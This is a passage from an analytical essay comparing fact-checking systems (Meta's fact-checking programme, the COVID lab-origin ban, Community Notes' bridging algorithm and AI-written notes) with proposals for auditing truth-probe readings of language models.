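The programme still runs outside the United States. Its checkers must hold a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or, in Europe, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. The Guardian Nigeria's *How Meta's fact-checking programme works* explains that the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that trains journalists, set up the IFCN in 2015. Certified organisations may not affiliate with parties or campaign for policies, and the IFCN reviews them every year. Poynter runs the IFCN and also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known checkers.

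Meta's software looks for posts likely to be false, using signals such as user reports and comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show a suspect post to fewer people before anyone has checked it. Checkers can pick from these posts or find their own, and PolitiFact says it chooses by its own editorial standards. Meta wants checkers to focus on "provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential". It also exempted politicians and candidates, over the checkers' objections, so the programme left out many of the statements voters most wanted someone to rule on.

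The checker then gives the post one of six ratings. Meta wrote the definitions but does not change individual ratings, according to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. What follows depends on the rating:

| Rating | Notice on the post | Effect on the post's reach |
|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Large reduction |
| Partly False | Yes | Smaller reduction |
| Missing Context | Yes | Emphasis on adding information instead |
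| Satire or True | No | No restriction |

Meta also rejects advertisements with any of the first four ratings, and accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered material can stop being recommended and lose advertising income. Meta does not remove a post just because a fact-checker rated it, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*.

The journalists therefore decide whether a post is false, and the company decides how to penalize the person who posted it. An adjudicator using truth probes would need the same separation. A probe reading of 0.08 has no effect on a chatbot until someone decides what consequence it should have, and that person should have to defend the consequence separately from the reading.

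Meta's software extends a post's rating to identical and nearly identical copies. It generally doesn't apply the rating to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false statement true. That limit is sensible, but probe readings need a stricter one, because Haller and colleagues found that even typing errors, which don't change a claim's meaning, can degrade a probe's performance.

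### The end of the American programme

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on January 7, 2025 that the company would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. According to PBS, Meta said that expert checkers had their own biases and ended up checking too much material. Zuckerberg called the checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created.

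The checkers replied two days later in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They wrote that they had never had the power to remove anything and that Meta's own staff had decided how to label and demote posts. Some had suggested less intrusive labels, which Meta never adopted. They also pointed to the political timing. Donald Trump, then about to return to office, had said the change was "probably" a response to his threats against Zuckerberg.

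The checkers have the stronger argument on censorship, because Meta designed the penalties it was complaining about. The accusation of bias is harder to judge. According to the letter, Meta had released only limited information on the programme's results, despite repeated requests from checkers and researchers. Similarly, if only a developer held a full set of probe readings, it could accuse an auditor of bias, or defend itself against the same charge, and nobody outside could check.

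Meta stopped letting American fact-checkers rate new posts on April 7, 2025, according to Fox Business' *Meta announces it will officially end fact-checking across its US platforms*. It replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. In September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that fact-checking there is unchanged for now, but Meta intends to phase it out if the tests go well. Meta has not said when. Its Oversight Board has asked it to keep the fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

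The loss of Meta's support matters because fact-checkers often depend on money from platforms. The *2026 census* (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2026) cites an IFCN survey of more than 100 fact-checkers in which three-quarters reported being financially vulnerable or in crisis. Probe auditors would face a similar problem if the developers they audited also paid them.

### Choosing, dividing and rating a claim

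Academics criticized fact-checking before Zuckerberg did, and more specifically. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that checkers wrongly assume political facts are unambiguous, and so tend to see lies where there is a real dispute. They objected to how checkers choose statements, and to checkers treating several facts as one and rating predictions.

The choice of which statements to check can mislead readers even when every rating is right. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 factual statements in a year and 50 are false. A checker looks for suspicious ones, examines 60 and correctly finds that 45 are false. A newspaper that reports "75 percent of checked statements were false" is accurate, but many readers will think the politician lies most of the time, when only 5 percent of all the statements were false. Another checker who picks statements differently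 will reach a different score from the same 1,000 statements.

Who selects the claims to check can also determine which falsehoods get corrected. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a corrective note on only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of AFP, a news agency, had debunked since April 2025. Meta replied that its users now label twice as many posts a day as the American checkers did. Both figures can be right if the users and the journalists are correcting different posts.

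Choosing which sentences to probe is like choosing which claims to fact-check, but it is easier to abuse in one respect. A fact-check takes hours or days of reporting, while a probe can score thousands of sentences with little effort. An auditor could try 50 wordings of a claim about election fraud and publish only the three that embarrass the developer, and the developer could publish only those that make it look good. Requiring the auditor to publish the list of sentences before running the probe, and every reading afterward, might guard against this.

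The second objection is that when a statement contains several facts, the choice to rate it whole or in parts affects the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, "Crime doubled after the city cut its police budget" gives a number and an order of events, and implies a cause. A checker who rates the whole sentence may call it "half true" without telling the reader which part is true. A checker who splits it may find that the number and the order are right but that criminologists dispute the cause, and must then decide whether the politician was really claiming that the cut caused the rise.

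Probes have the same problem, without an editor to explain the choice. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simpler statements did badly on ones that combined many facts. Splitting a statement into parts might help, but someone then has to combine the scores. If each of three parts scores 0.9, their average is 0.9 and their product is about 0.73. The product is the probability that all three parts are true only if the scores are real probabilities and the parts are independent, and neither is a safe assumption.

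Nobody can check today whether a bill will destroy a million jobs, although a fact-checker can judge whether the forecast follows from the evidence offered for it. As with value judgements, someone would have to exclude forecasts before running a truth probe.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had a selection problem of their own, because they drew examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Those examples were weak evidence about organisations that did. This is a fair reply to their more sweeping conclusions. For example, a checker can show that a video of a flood comes from another country and another year without making a naive assumption about political facts.

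But the reply does not answer the specific objections. Uscinski (2015) complained in a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, that Amazeen ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes. He was right that the difference matters. Fact-checkers can respect it without closing down, and Meta tried to do so, at least in its stated policy, by preferring "provably false" claims.

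### When fact-checkers check the same claim

Amazeen had also found that fact-checkers rarely contradicted each other, which one would not expect if they were imposing their own opinions. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 elections that at least two of three leading fact-checkers had examined. The fact-checkers agreed on 95 to 100 percent of the claims, depending on the year and which checkers were compared.

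Later research was less favorable to fact-checkers. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on ratings in the middle of the scale, such as "Half True" and "Mostly False". Lim suggests that this is partly because politicians use deliberately ambiguous language.

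An earlier draft put a number on the overall agreement. Its abstract, which an economics blog reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and calls this much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

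Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. If two checkers each rate 90 percent of claims false, they would agree on 82 percent of claims (0.9² + 0.1²) even if they assigned those ratings at random, so 95 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.72. Campaign advertisements that attract fact-checkers may well be mostly misleading, in which case some of the agreement Amazeen found was easy to achieve.

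Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, worked on a much larger scale. They collected more than 22,000 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that began by investigating urban legends, and used software to find claims that both had checked. They found 749 matches, about 6.5 percent of the total from either site. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then read the other 228 and recorded why the ratings differed:

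| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The sites use different rating scales | 98 |
| The sites emphasised different parts of the story | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found a claim unproven that PolitiFact could debunk | 13 |
| The verdicts really conflicted | 1 |

The only conflict was over a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, later a Republican presidential candidate, wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes rated the claim "Mostly True" because it took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because it took the word to include all Americans.

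Lee and colleagues' headline result of one conflict in 749 excludes differences they could explain, while Lim's kappa of 0.52 compares the ratings that readers actually saw. The raw figures may not be far apart. A kappa of 0.52 corresponds to 76 percent agreement with two equally common ratings and about 62 percent with five, and Lee and colleagues' 69.6 percent falls between them. Lim also studied statements by politicians, who often phrase them to be hard to pin down, whereas Snopes checks many rumours that have a yes-or-no answer.

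Some of Lee and colleagues' adjustments are more generous than others. Different names for the same verdict are harmless, but a difference in emphasis is closer to a real disagreement, because much of a fact-checker's job is deciding which part of a claim matters. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up. The manual reading also covered only pairs with different ratings, so it would have missed any wrongly matched pairs with the same rating.

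In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements by Trump. The outlets almost always agreed on whether a statement was false, but only moderately on how deceptive it was, which helps reconcile the earlier studies. Poynter (2017) had similarly described assigning a rating on a scale as "an editorial, not a scientific, method". This is a reason not to read much into the difference between truth probe scores of 0.6 and 0.8, even when both are clearly on the same side of the threshold between true and false.

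Lee and colleagues could sort the disagreements only because both sites publish their reasoning. Anyone who reads the two articles on Carson can see that the sites disagreed about the meaning of one word. A probe would give his sentence a single number without indicating which meaning it applied to. If two probes disagreed, an adjudicator could find out why only through further experiments.

Uscinski objected that agreement among fact-checkers might reflect shared political biases rather than the truth. Suppose two checkers give true-or-false verdicts and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64 percent of claims and both are wrong on 4 percent, so a shared verdict is correct about 94 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a shared verdict is correct only 80 percent of the time, the same as one checker's verdict alone.

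Truth probes on different language models are probably closer to the second case, since the models share much of their training text, including fact-checks. If a probe reading agrees with PolitiFact, the model may have learned from PolitiFact's article, so an auditor should not count the two as independent evidence.

### The laboratory-origin claim

All of this concerns fact-checkers judging claims one at a time, with penalties short of removal. During the pandemic, Facebook went further and banned certain claims, including one about the origin of COVID-19.

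In February 2020, prominent scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus did not have a natural origin. A widely cited paper in *Nature Medicine* the next month found no laboratory scenario plausible. When a guest on Tucker Carlson's television programme said in September 2020 that the virus came from a laboratory, PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire".

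On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook expanded the list of false claims it would remove. The additions included claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" and that vaccines were toxic or caused autism. Facebook said people who kept sharing such claims could lose their accounts. The next day, a WHO-convened team of international and Chinese scientists said in Wuhan that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely".

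That apparent consensus lasted only weeks. When the team's full report appeared at the end of March, the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open and that the laboratory question needed more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that accidental release and natural spillover were both still viable. A few days later, PolitiFact withdrew its 2020 fact-check from its database, explaining that other experts now disputed what its sources had told it. On May 26, President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. The same day, Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim, ending a rule that had lasted three and a half months.

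Official assessments have kept moving since then:

| Date | Body | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin with low confidence; one favoured a laboratory with moderate confidence; the rest were undecided |
| February 2023 | US Energy Department | Moved from undecided to a laboratory, with low confidence |
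| January 2025 | CIA | Moved from undecided to a laboratory, with low confidence |
| April 2025 | White House | Put up a website presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group | Said the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but could not rule out a laboratory without data that China had not supplied |

None of these bodies published evidence that settled the matter, and the CIA reportedly changed its view based on a new review of old intelligence. So someone enforcing whatever view the American government held at the time would have removed one set of posts in early 2021 and might now be removing posts that say the opposite.

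Facebook's wording made things worse. "Man-made" means that people engineered the virus, but a laboratory could also have leaked a natural virus that its staff had collected. In 2021 most of the intelligence agencies thought, with low confidence, that nobody had engineered it, and some agencies that now favour a laboratory origin have never said that anyone did. A careful moderator could have removed posts about engineering and left posts about an accident. It is unclear how consistently Facebook's moderators did this, and people who wanted to discuss an accident had good reason to expect Facebook to remove their posts.

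Nobody knows whether the claim Facebook banned was true, but the rule was a mistake even if the virus came from an animal. In February 2021 the evidence supported something like "most experts think this is unlikely", but Facebook removed the claim as though experts had proved it false. Removal also makes a wrong consensus harder to correct, because it silences people who might point out the error. A label linking to the experts' reasons would have kept the argument visible.

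Facebook had a reasonable case for acting on some of the other claims on the list before it was certain they were false. If people refuse a vaccine because of a false rumour, they may die before researchers finish another study. The claim about the virus's origin was not urgent in that way, though it may have encouraged hostility towards Asian people. A platform can defend enforcing a provisional consensus if waiting would do great harm and the evidence is already strong. Facebook put the origin claim on the same list as claims that met both conditions, even though the harm from waiting was not large and the evidence was not strong.

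If a developer had labeled every claim on Facebook's February 2021 list as false, a probe trained on those labels would have reproduced Facebook's verdict. The probe would not have changed when Facebook removed the claim from the list in May. Snopes and PolitiFact can add a correction to an old article, but a developer has to learn that a label is no longer justified and then refit the probe.

Correcting a probe's labels would not change what the model learned from its training text. If readings mainly reflect that text, a probe with uncontroversial labels might still have given the claim a low reading on a model trained on writing from 2020, and might give it a higher one on a model trained five years later, even though the decisive evidence is still missing. An adjudicator who treated either reading as grounds for removing an answer would repeat Facebook's mistake, and would find it harder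 to notice because the consensus would be expressed as a number.

### Do unequal outcomes prove bias?

Platforms do sometimes penalise conservatives more, and conservatives often argue that this must mean the platforms are biased. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

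That ratio alone can't show whether Twitter was biased. Leaving aside mistaken penalties, the share of a group that is penalised equals the share that breaks the rules multiplied by the chance that Twitter penalises a rule-breaker. The ratio would be 4.4 if the Trump group broke the rules 4.4 times as often and Twitter treated everyone alike. It would also be 4.4 if that group broke the rules 2.2 times as often and Twitter was twice as likely to penalise its rule-breakers. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an estimate of each group's rule-breaking that doesn't rely on Twitter's decisions.

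Mosleh and colleagues looked at the news sites each group linked to. The Trump group shared far more links to low-quality sites. Because the professionals who rate news sites might lean left, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone. The difference remained. They found a similar pattern in seven other datasets, from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

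This is strong evidence that a neutral rule against misinformation would have penalised the two groups unequally, but it does not rule out that Twitter was also biased. People can share a link to a low-quality site without sharing a false story, and Twitter suspends accounts for many other reasons, including automated activity, which also appeared to be more common in the Trump group.

The same reasoning applies to Zuckerberg's complaint about fact-checkers. Comparing how many conservative and liberal posts they rated false would not establish whether they were biased. If one side shares more falsehoods, a checker can produce equal totals only by overlooking some of that side's false posts or looking harder for the other side's.

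The leftward lean in Kozlowski and colleagues' probe readings calls for the same caution. Requiring a probe to rate equal shares of each side's claims as true would be a poor remedy, because a developer could comply by changing which claims are on the list. Mosleh and colleagues' use of Republican raters suggests a better test. An auditor could ask people from the side the probe tends to rule against to label a set of factual claims, then count the probe's errors against their labels. If the lean disappeared, the original labels would need rechecking. If it persisted, the people alleging bias would have to explain why their own side's labels had produced the same result.

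## Can agreement across political divides replace a referee?

Mosleh and colleagues answered a charge of bias by using ratings from Republicans alone. X, formerly Twitter, applies a similar check to every correction it publishes. Its Community Notes system, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, ranks judgements by whether people who usually disagree both endorse them, a method called bridging. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm when it dropped its American fact-checkers. In both systems, no journalist or official rules on the facts. Bridging might therefore seem to let us handle probe readings without giving anyone the power to declare what is true.

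### How the algorithm works

Volunteers write short notes explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then models the rating that rater u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average across all ratings, and i_u is the rater's leniency. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint do not explain.

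The algorithm infers viewpoints from who votes with whom, without using anyone's stated politics, and in the United States these viewpoints fall close to the usual left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95 percent of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and 95 percent of those on Democratic members' posts fell on the other.

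X finds the values by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large numbers. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03). So if shared viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain a vote, the fit attributes most of it to viewpoint. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further conditions. The 0.40 threshold has not changed since the original paper, *Birdwatch* (2022). X recalculates the scores every hour and fixes a note's status after two weeks.

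Suppose three notes each receive 20 helpful votes. Every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them, so a helpful vote leaves 0.8 to explain. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about 8.97 ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. For a note with ten helpful votes from each camp, viewpoint explains nothing, and

i_n = (0.8 × 20) / (20 + 8.97) ≈ 0.55.

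If all 20 votes come from the +1 camp, the fit has to divide the 0.8 between i_n and f_n. It minimises

20(0.8 − i_n − f_n)² + 8.97 i_n² + 1.79 f_n²,

where 1.79 is a fifth of 8.97. At the minimum, f_n is five times i_n. The third note also has 20 helpful votes from one camp, but 20 raters from the other camp vote it not helpful.

| Helpful votes | Not-helpful votes | i_n | f_n | Does X show it? |
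|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from each camp | None | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 from one camp | None | 0.12 | 0.62 | No |
| 20 from one camp | 20 from the other camp | 0.25 | 0.48 | No |

The example holds the raters' numbers fixed, whereas X estimates the raters' and notes' numbers together, but its algorithm separates notes in the same way. It also holds back notes with few ratings. With only four helpful votes from each camp, the first note would score 0.38 and stay hidden. No part of the calculation measures whether a note is correct.

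### How well lay raters do

Bridging can only work if ordinary people are reasonably good at judging claims. The best-known test of this is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the researchers 207 articles, chosen largely because its software had flagged them as possibly false or because they were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 after reading only the headline and opening lines.

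The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When the laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating from a politically balanced group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and a group of 22 reached 0.66. This comparison slightly overstates how well the laypeople did, because they were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. Still, the result is impressive for people who did no research, and they did about as well on political articles as on others.

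The laypeople were less accurate on articles that divided the professional fact-checkers. When all three fact-checkers agreed, a large enough group of laypeople rated a randomly chosen true article above an untrue one 90 to 92 percent of the time. When the fact-checkers disagreed, the figure was 74 to 78 percent.

Allen and colleagues also assigned the articles at random and averaged the answers, so every article got a score. On X, volunteers choose what to rate, and the algorithm can withhold a note indefinitely.

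The notes that X does show seem to be good. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, cite a study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *The trust consensus paradox* that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, partly because a note explains what is wrong with a post.

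Notes also reduce sharing, but they arrive late. Miller and colleagues cite one estimate that reposts fall by 46 percent once a note appears, and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes shown in early 2025 took more than 15 hours to appear after the original post. According to research that Laprevotte cites, about 80 percent of a post's engagement has usually happened by the time a note is visible. If the note then halves the remaining 20 percent, it reduces total engagement by only 10 percent.

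### The notes that X never shows

Most notes never appear at all. Of the notes written up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had shown 12 percent and rated 3 percent not helpful. The other 85 percent remained unresolved. Notes about elections did worse than the average for the same period in all four countries they examined:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
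|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X showed 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which have no party to defend them.

A note can remain unresolved because too few people rated it, so an unresolved note isn't necessarily evidence of political disagreement. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unresolved notes that met all the main algorithm's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most of these notes will probably never get those ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 69 percent received no further ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

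Other notes have plenty of ratings, but the raters disagree. In June 2026, an automated news feed updated the vote totals of Spencer Pratt's rivals for mayor of Los Angeles about a minute before it updated his. Somebody took a screenshot in between, and posts on X claimed that Pratt, a conservative, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county's records showed this, and the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

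DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes about the claim on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one corrected the claim, and X showed none of them. Nearly all of these had enough ratings but were deadlocked, like the third note in the example above. Another eight notes defended the false claim, and X did not show those either.

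### Is silence the right answer?

The Los Angeles case supports the main objection to bridging, that agreement between parties is not the same as truth and is rarest on the claims people most want settled. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti likewise say that the system relies on "consensus rather than factuality". DiResta describes party-line disagreement as a veto over a basic fact-check.

Defenders of bridging can reply that showing nothing is sometimes right. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, project leader Keith Coleman recalls that COVID-19 was a useful test during the design because it was so divisive. In February 2021, for example, a platform that waited for both sides to agree would probably have attached nothing to posts about the virus leaking from a laboratory, which would have been better than removing them, as Facebook did.

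The reply works for the laboratory claim because the evidence is unsettled, not because people disagree about it. People also disagreed about the Los Angeles votes, where the evidence was overwhelming. An adjudicator who looked only at the ratings would see a deadlock in both cases and could not tell in which one silence was appropriate. The claim of massive fraud in 2020 would very likely produce a deadlock too, so a determined minority of raters could keep bridging from upholding even the clearest factual record.

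The absence of a warning can also mislead people into thinking that somebody has verified the claim, an "implied truth effect" that Allen and colleagues mention. A platform could reduce this risk by saying that raters could not agree, though readers may then assume that the evidence is evenly balanced.

X also decides how much polarising content the system leaves unresolved, because it sets the threshold and the penalties, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20 would let through the note that every rater in one camp had rejected, unless another condition stopped it. So bridging moves the referee's power from individual rulings to the design of the formula. Outsiders can at least check how X uses that power. In *Request a Note* (2025), researchers reran the algorithm on X's public data and matched 99.7 percent of the statuses X had assigned.

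### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI systems that propose notes, while people still rate the notes. The largest of these systems, X's own Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. By late September, X was showing 86 percent more notes a day than before the programme began.

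AI-written notes are also more likely to be shown than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. The gap was wider for notes on politics, with 15.8 percent of AI notes shown and 5.7 percent of human ones.

These figures compare notes on different posts, and AI writers may be choosing easier posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). X showed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human notes. Much of that difference probably came from timing, since the AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

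In individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the AI did little to win over the side that was already the hardest to please.

X's Community Writer learns directly from ratings. X trained one of its two writing models on what raters had found helpful. A separate model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note, and another withdraws notes with poor early ratings. This saves volunteers' time, since the writer used only 22 percent of all ratings. But a system that learns to avoid notes likely to fail may also learn to avoid claims that divide the parties, even when the correction is plainly right.

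AI writers make factual errors too. X has a tool that drafts notes with AI and revises them using raters' suggestions. In the Los Angeles case, DiResta found that the tool had checked whether the screenshot was real rather than whether the claim was true. Its first draft wrongly stated that Pratt had received no votes in the batch. The tool later corrected the note, and the raters never approved the wrong version.

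### Meta's version

Meta's system is newer and harder to assess. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that more than 1.4 million people had signed up in the United States after a year and a half, and that Meta had published just over 50,000 notes. According to Laprevotte, Meta publishes 6 percent of proposed notes.

Mündges contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. The gap exists mostly because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicate posts, while volunteers must write and rate a new note for each copy. A note also carries no penalty, so a post with a note can keep spreading as before.

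The notes have at least reached politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers were not allowed to check. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned politics, and some debunked politicians' claims. Many others offered opinions or needless context instead of a correction. Rating notes for helpfulness predictably produces this result, because a remark can seem helpful to both camps without establishing any fact. In an earlier comparison, Mantzarlis found notes on 20.5 percent of the X posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked, compared with 3 percent on Instagram.

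Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's. By November 2026, Meta's public dashboard still listed only the notes published in the previous 24 hours, so nobody outside the company could check how often raters fail to agree or on which subjects.

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* also raises the problem that the algorithm measures disagreement along one axis. Many countries are also divided by religion, language, ethnicity or caste, so a misleading note about a minority could win support from both ends of the main political scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps a single dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. Bridging would have the same limitation in international disputes. American liberals and conservatives may agree about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, but their agreement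 would not persuade the Chinese government that the process was neutral.

### Could bridging govern a truth probe?

No institution is known to have applied bridging to truth probes, so the following uses are proposals. Raters from different political camps could help choose the label set, decide which readings an auditor publishes, or judge the explanations that accompany those readings.

A builder could create the label set by asking both camps to mark statements true or false and keeping only the statements on which they agree. This would make it harder to claim that one party had chosen the labels. But it would make the label problem worse, because a probe that detected cross-party acceptance would fit these labels as well as one that detected truth. The set would also contain few disputed claims, so the probe would still have to extrapolate to them. The Community Writer shows that a model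 trained on bridged ratings can predict what both camps will approve, which is different from predicting what is correct.

It would be more useful for raters to agree on sources than on answers. Before anyone looks up a result, both camps might accept that certified county returns settle how many votes a candidate received. The builder would then take the label from the returns, even if one camp disliked it. This method would mark the claim about Pratt's votes false. It would produce no label for the origin of COVID-19, because no available source has the answer, and the builder should leave that claim out. Some people will reject every source in advance, but agreeing on a source is probably easier before the result is known than afterwards.

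Using bridging to choose which readings to publish would be a mistake if the raters could see the results. People who believe that massive fraud occurred in 2020 would have a reason to vote down a reading of 0.08 for that claim. Suppose an auditor probes 80 statements about scams and 20 about an American election, and raters approve the readings as often as they approved X's notes on those subjects. The auditor would publish about 31 readings on scams and one on the election. The election would account for a fifth of the statements tested but about 4 percent of the published readings, so the probe would look far less controversial than it is.

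To fix this, raters could approve the label set, the exact wording of each statement and the baseline prompt before anyone runs the test. The auditor would then have to publish every reading. Raters could not approve thousands of readings one by one anyway. R Street Institute estimated that X uses 304 ratings for each AI note it shows, so at that rate publishing 1,000 readings would take about 300,000 ratings.

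Rating explanations is closest to what Community Notes already does. For the health department's chatbot, one explanation might be that the government's AI does not believe the government. Another might be that the chatbot stopped blaming a laboratory when the auditor removed the department's instructions, and that this does not show where the virus came from. The second explanation is more accurate, and people on both sides could accept it without giving up their view of the virus's origin.

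An explanation popular with both camps would not always be accurate. Raters might prefer a vague explanation that left out an awkward result. The laypeople in Allen and colleagues' study judged news headlines, and there is no comparable evidence that laypeople could spot a badly chosen baseline prompt or a label set that did not suit the claim. Someone with technical knowledge would have to check the explanation before it went to the raters.

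## When should people defer to an expert or an instrument?

Checking a label set or a baseline prompt takes technical knowledge that most people lack, so raters, ministers and newspaper readers would have to decide whom to believe. Philosophers have studied this decision mainly for human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson could either study the question directly or judge the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them such an advantage.

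Goldman lists five sources of evidence for deciding which experts to trust: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by qualified people (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose the health minister brings in a virologist who favours a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and the auditor brings a probe reading of 0.15. A citizen would have to weigh a person against an instrument that comes with only some of the evidence on Goldman's list.

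### What a probe can offer a layperson

The virologist can give reasons. The citizen may be unable to judge them but, as Goldman points out, can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. This is weak evidence, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. A probe offers even less evidence of this kind, because a reading of 0.15 has no premises to dispute. The auditor can defend the choice of labels and layer, but those arguments are about the measurement, not the virus.

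Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be a claim that two experts, X and Y, both accept. Once a layperson has taken X's opinion into account, Y's opinion multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

If Y blindly follows X, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether H is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same holds if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

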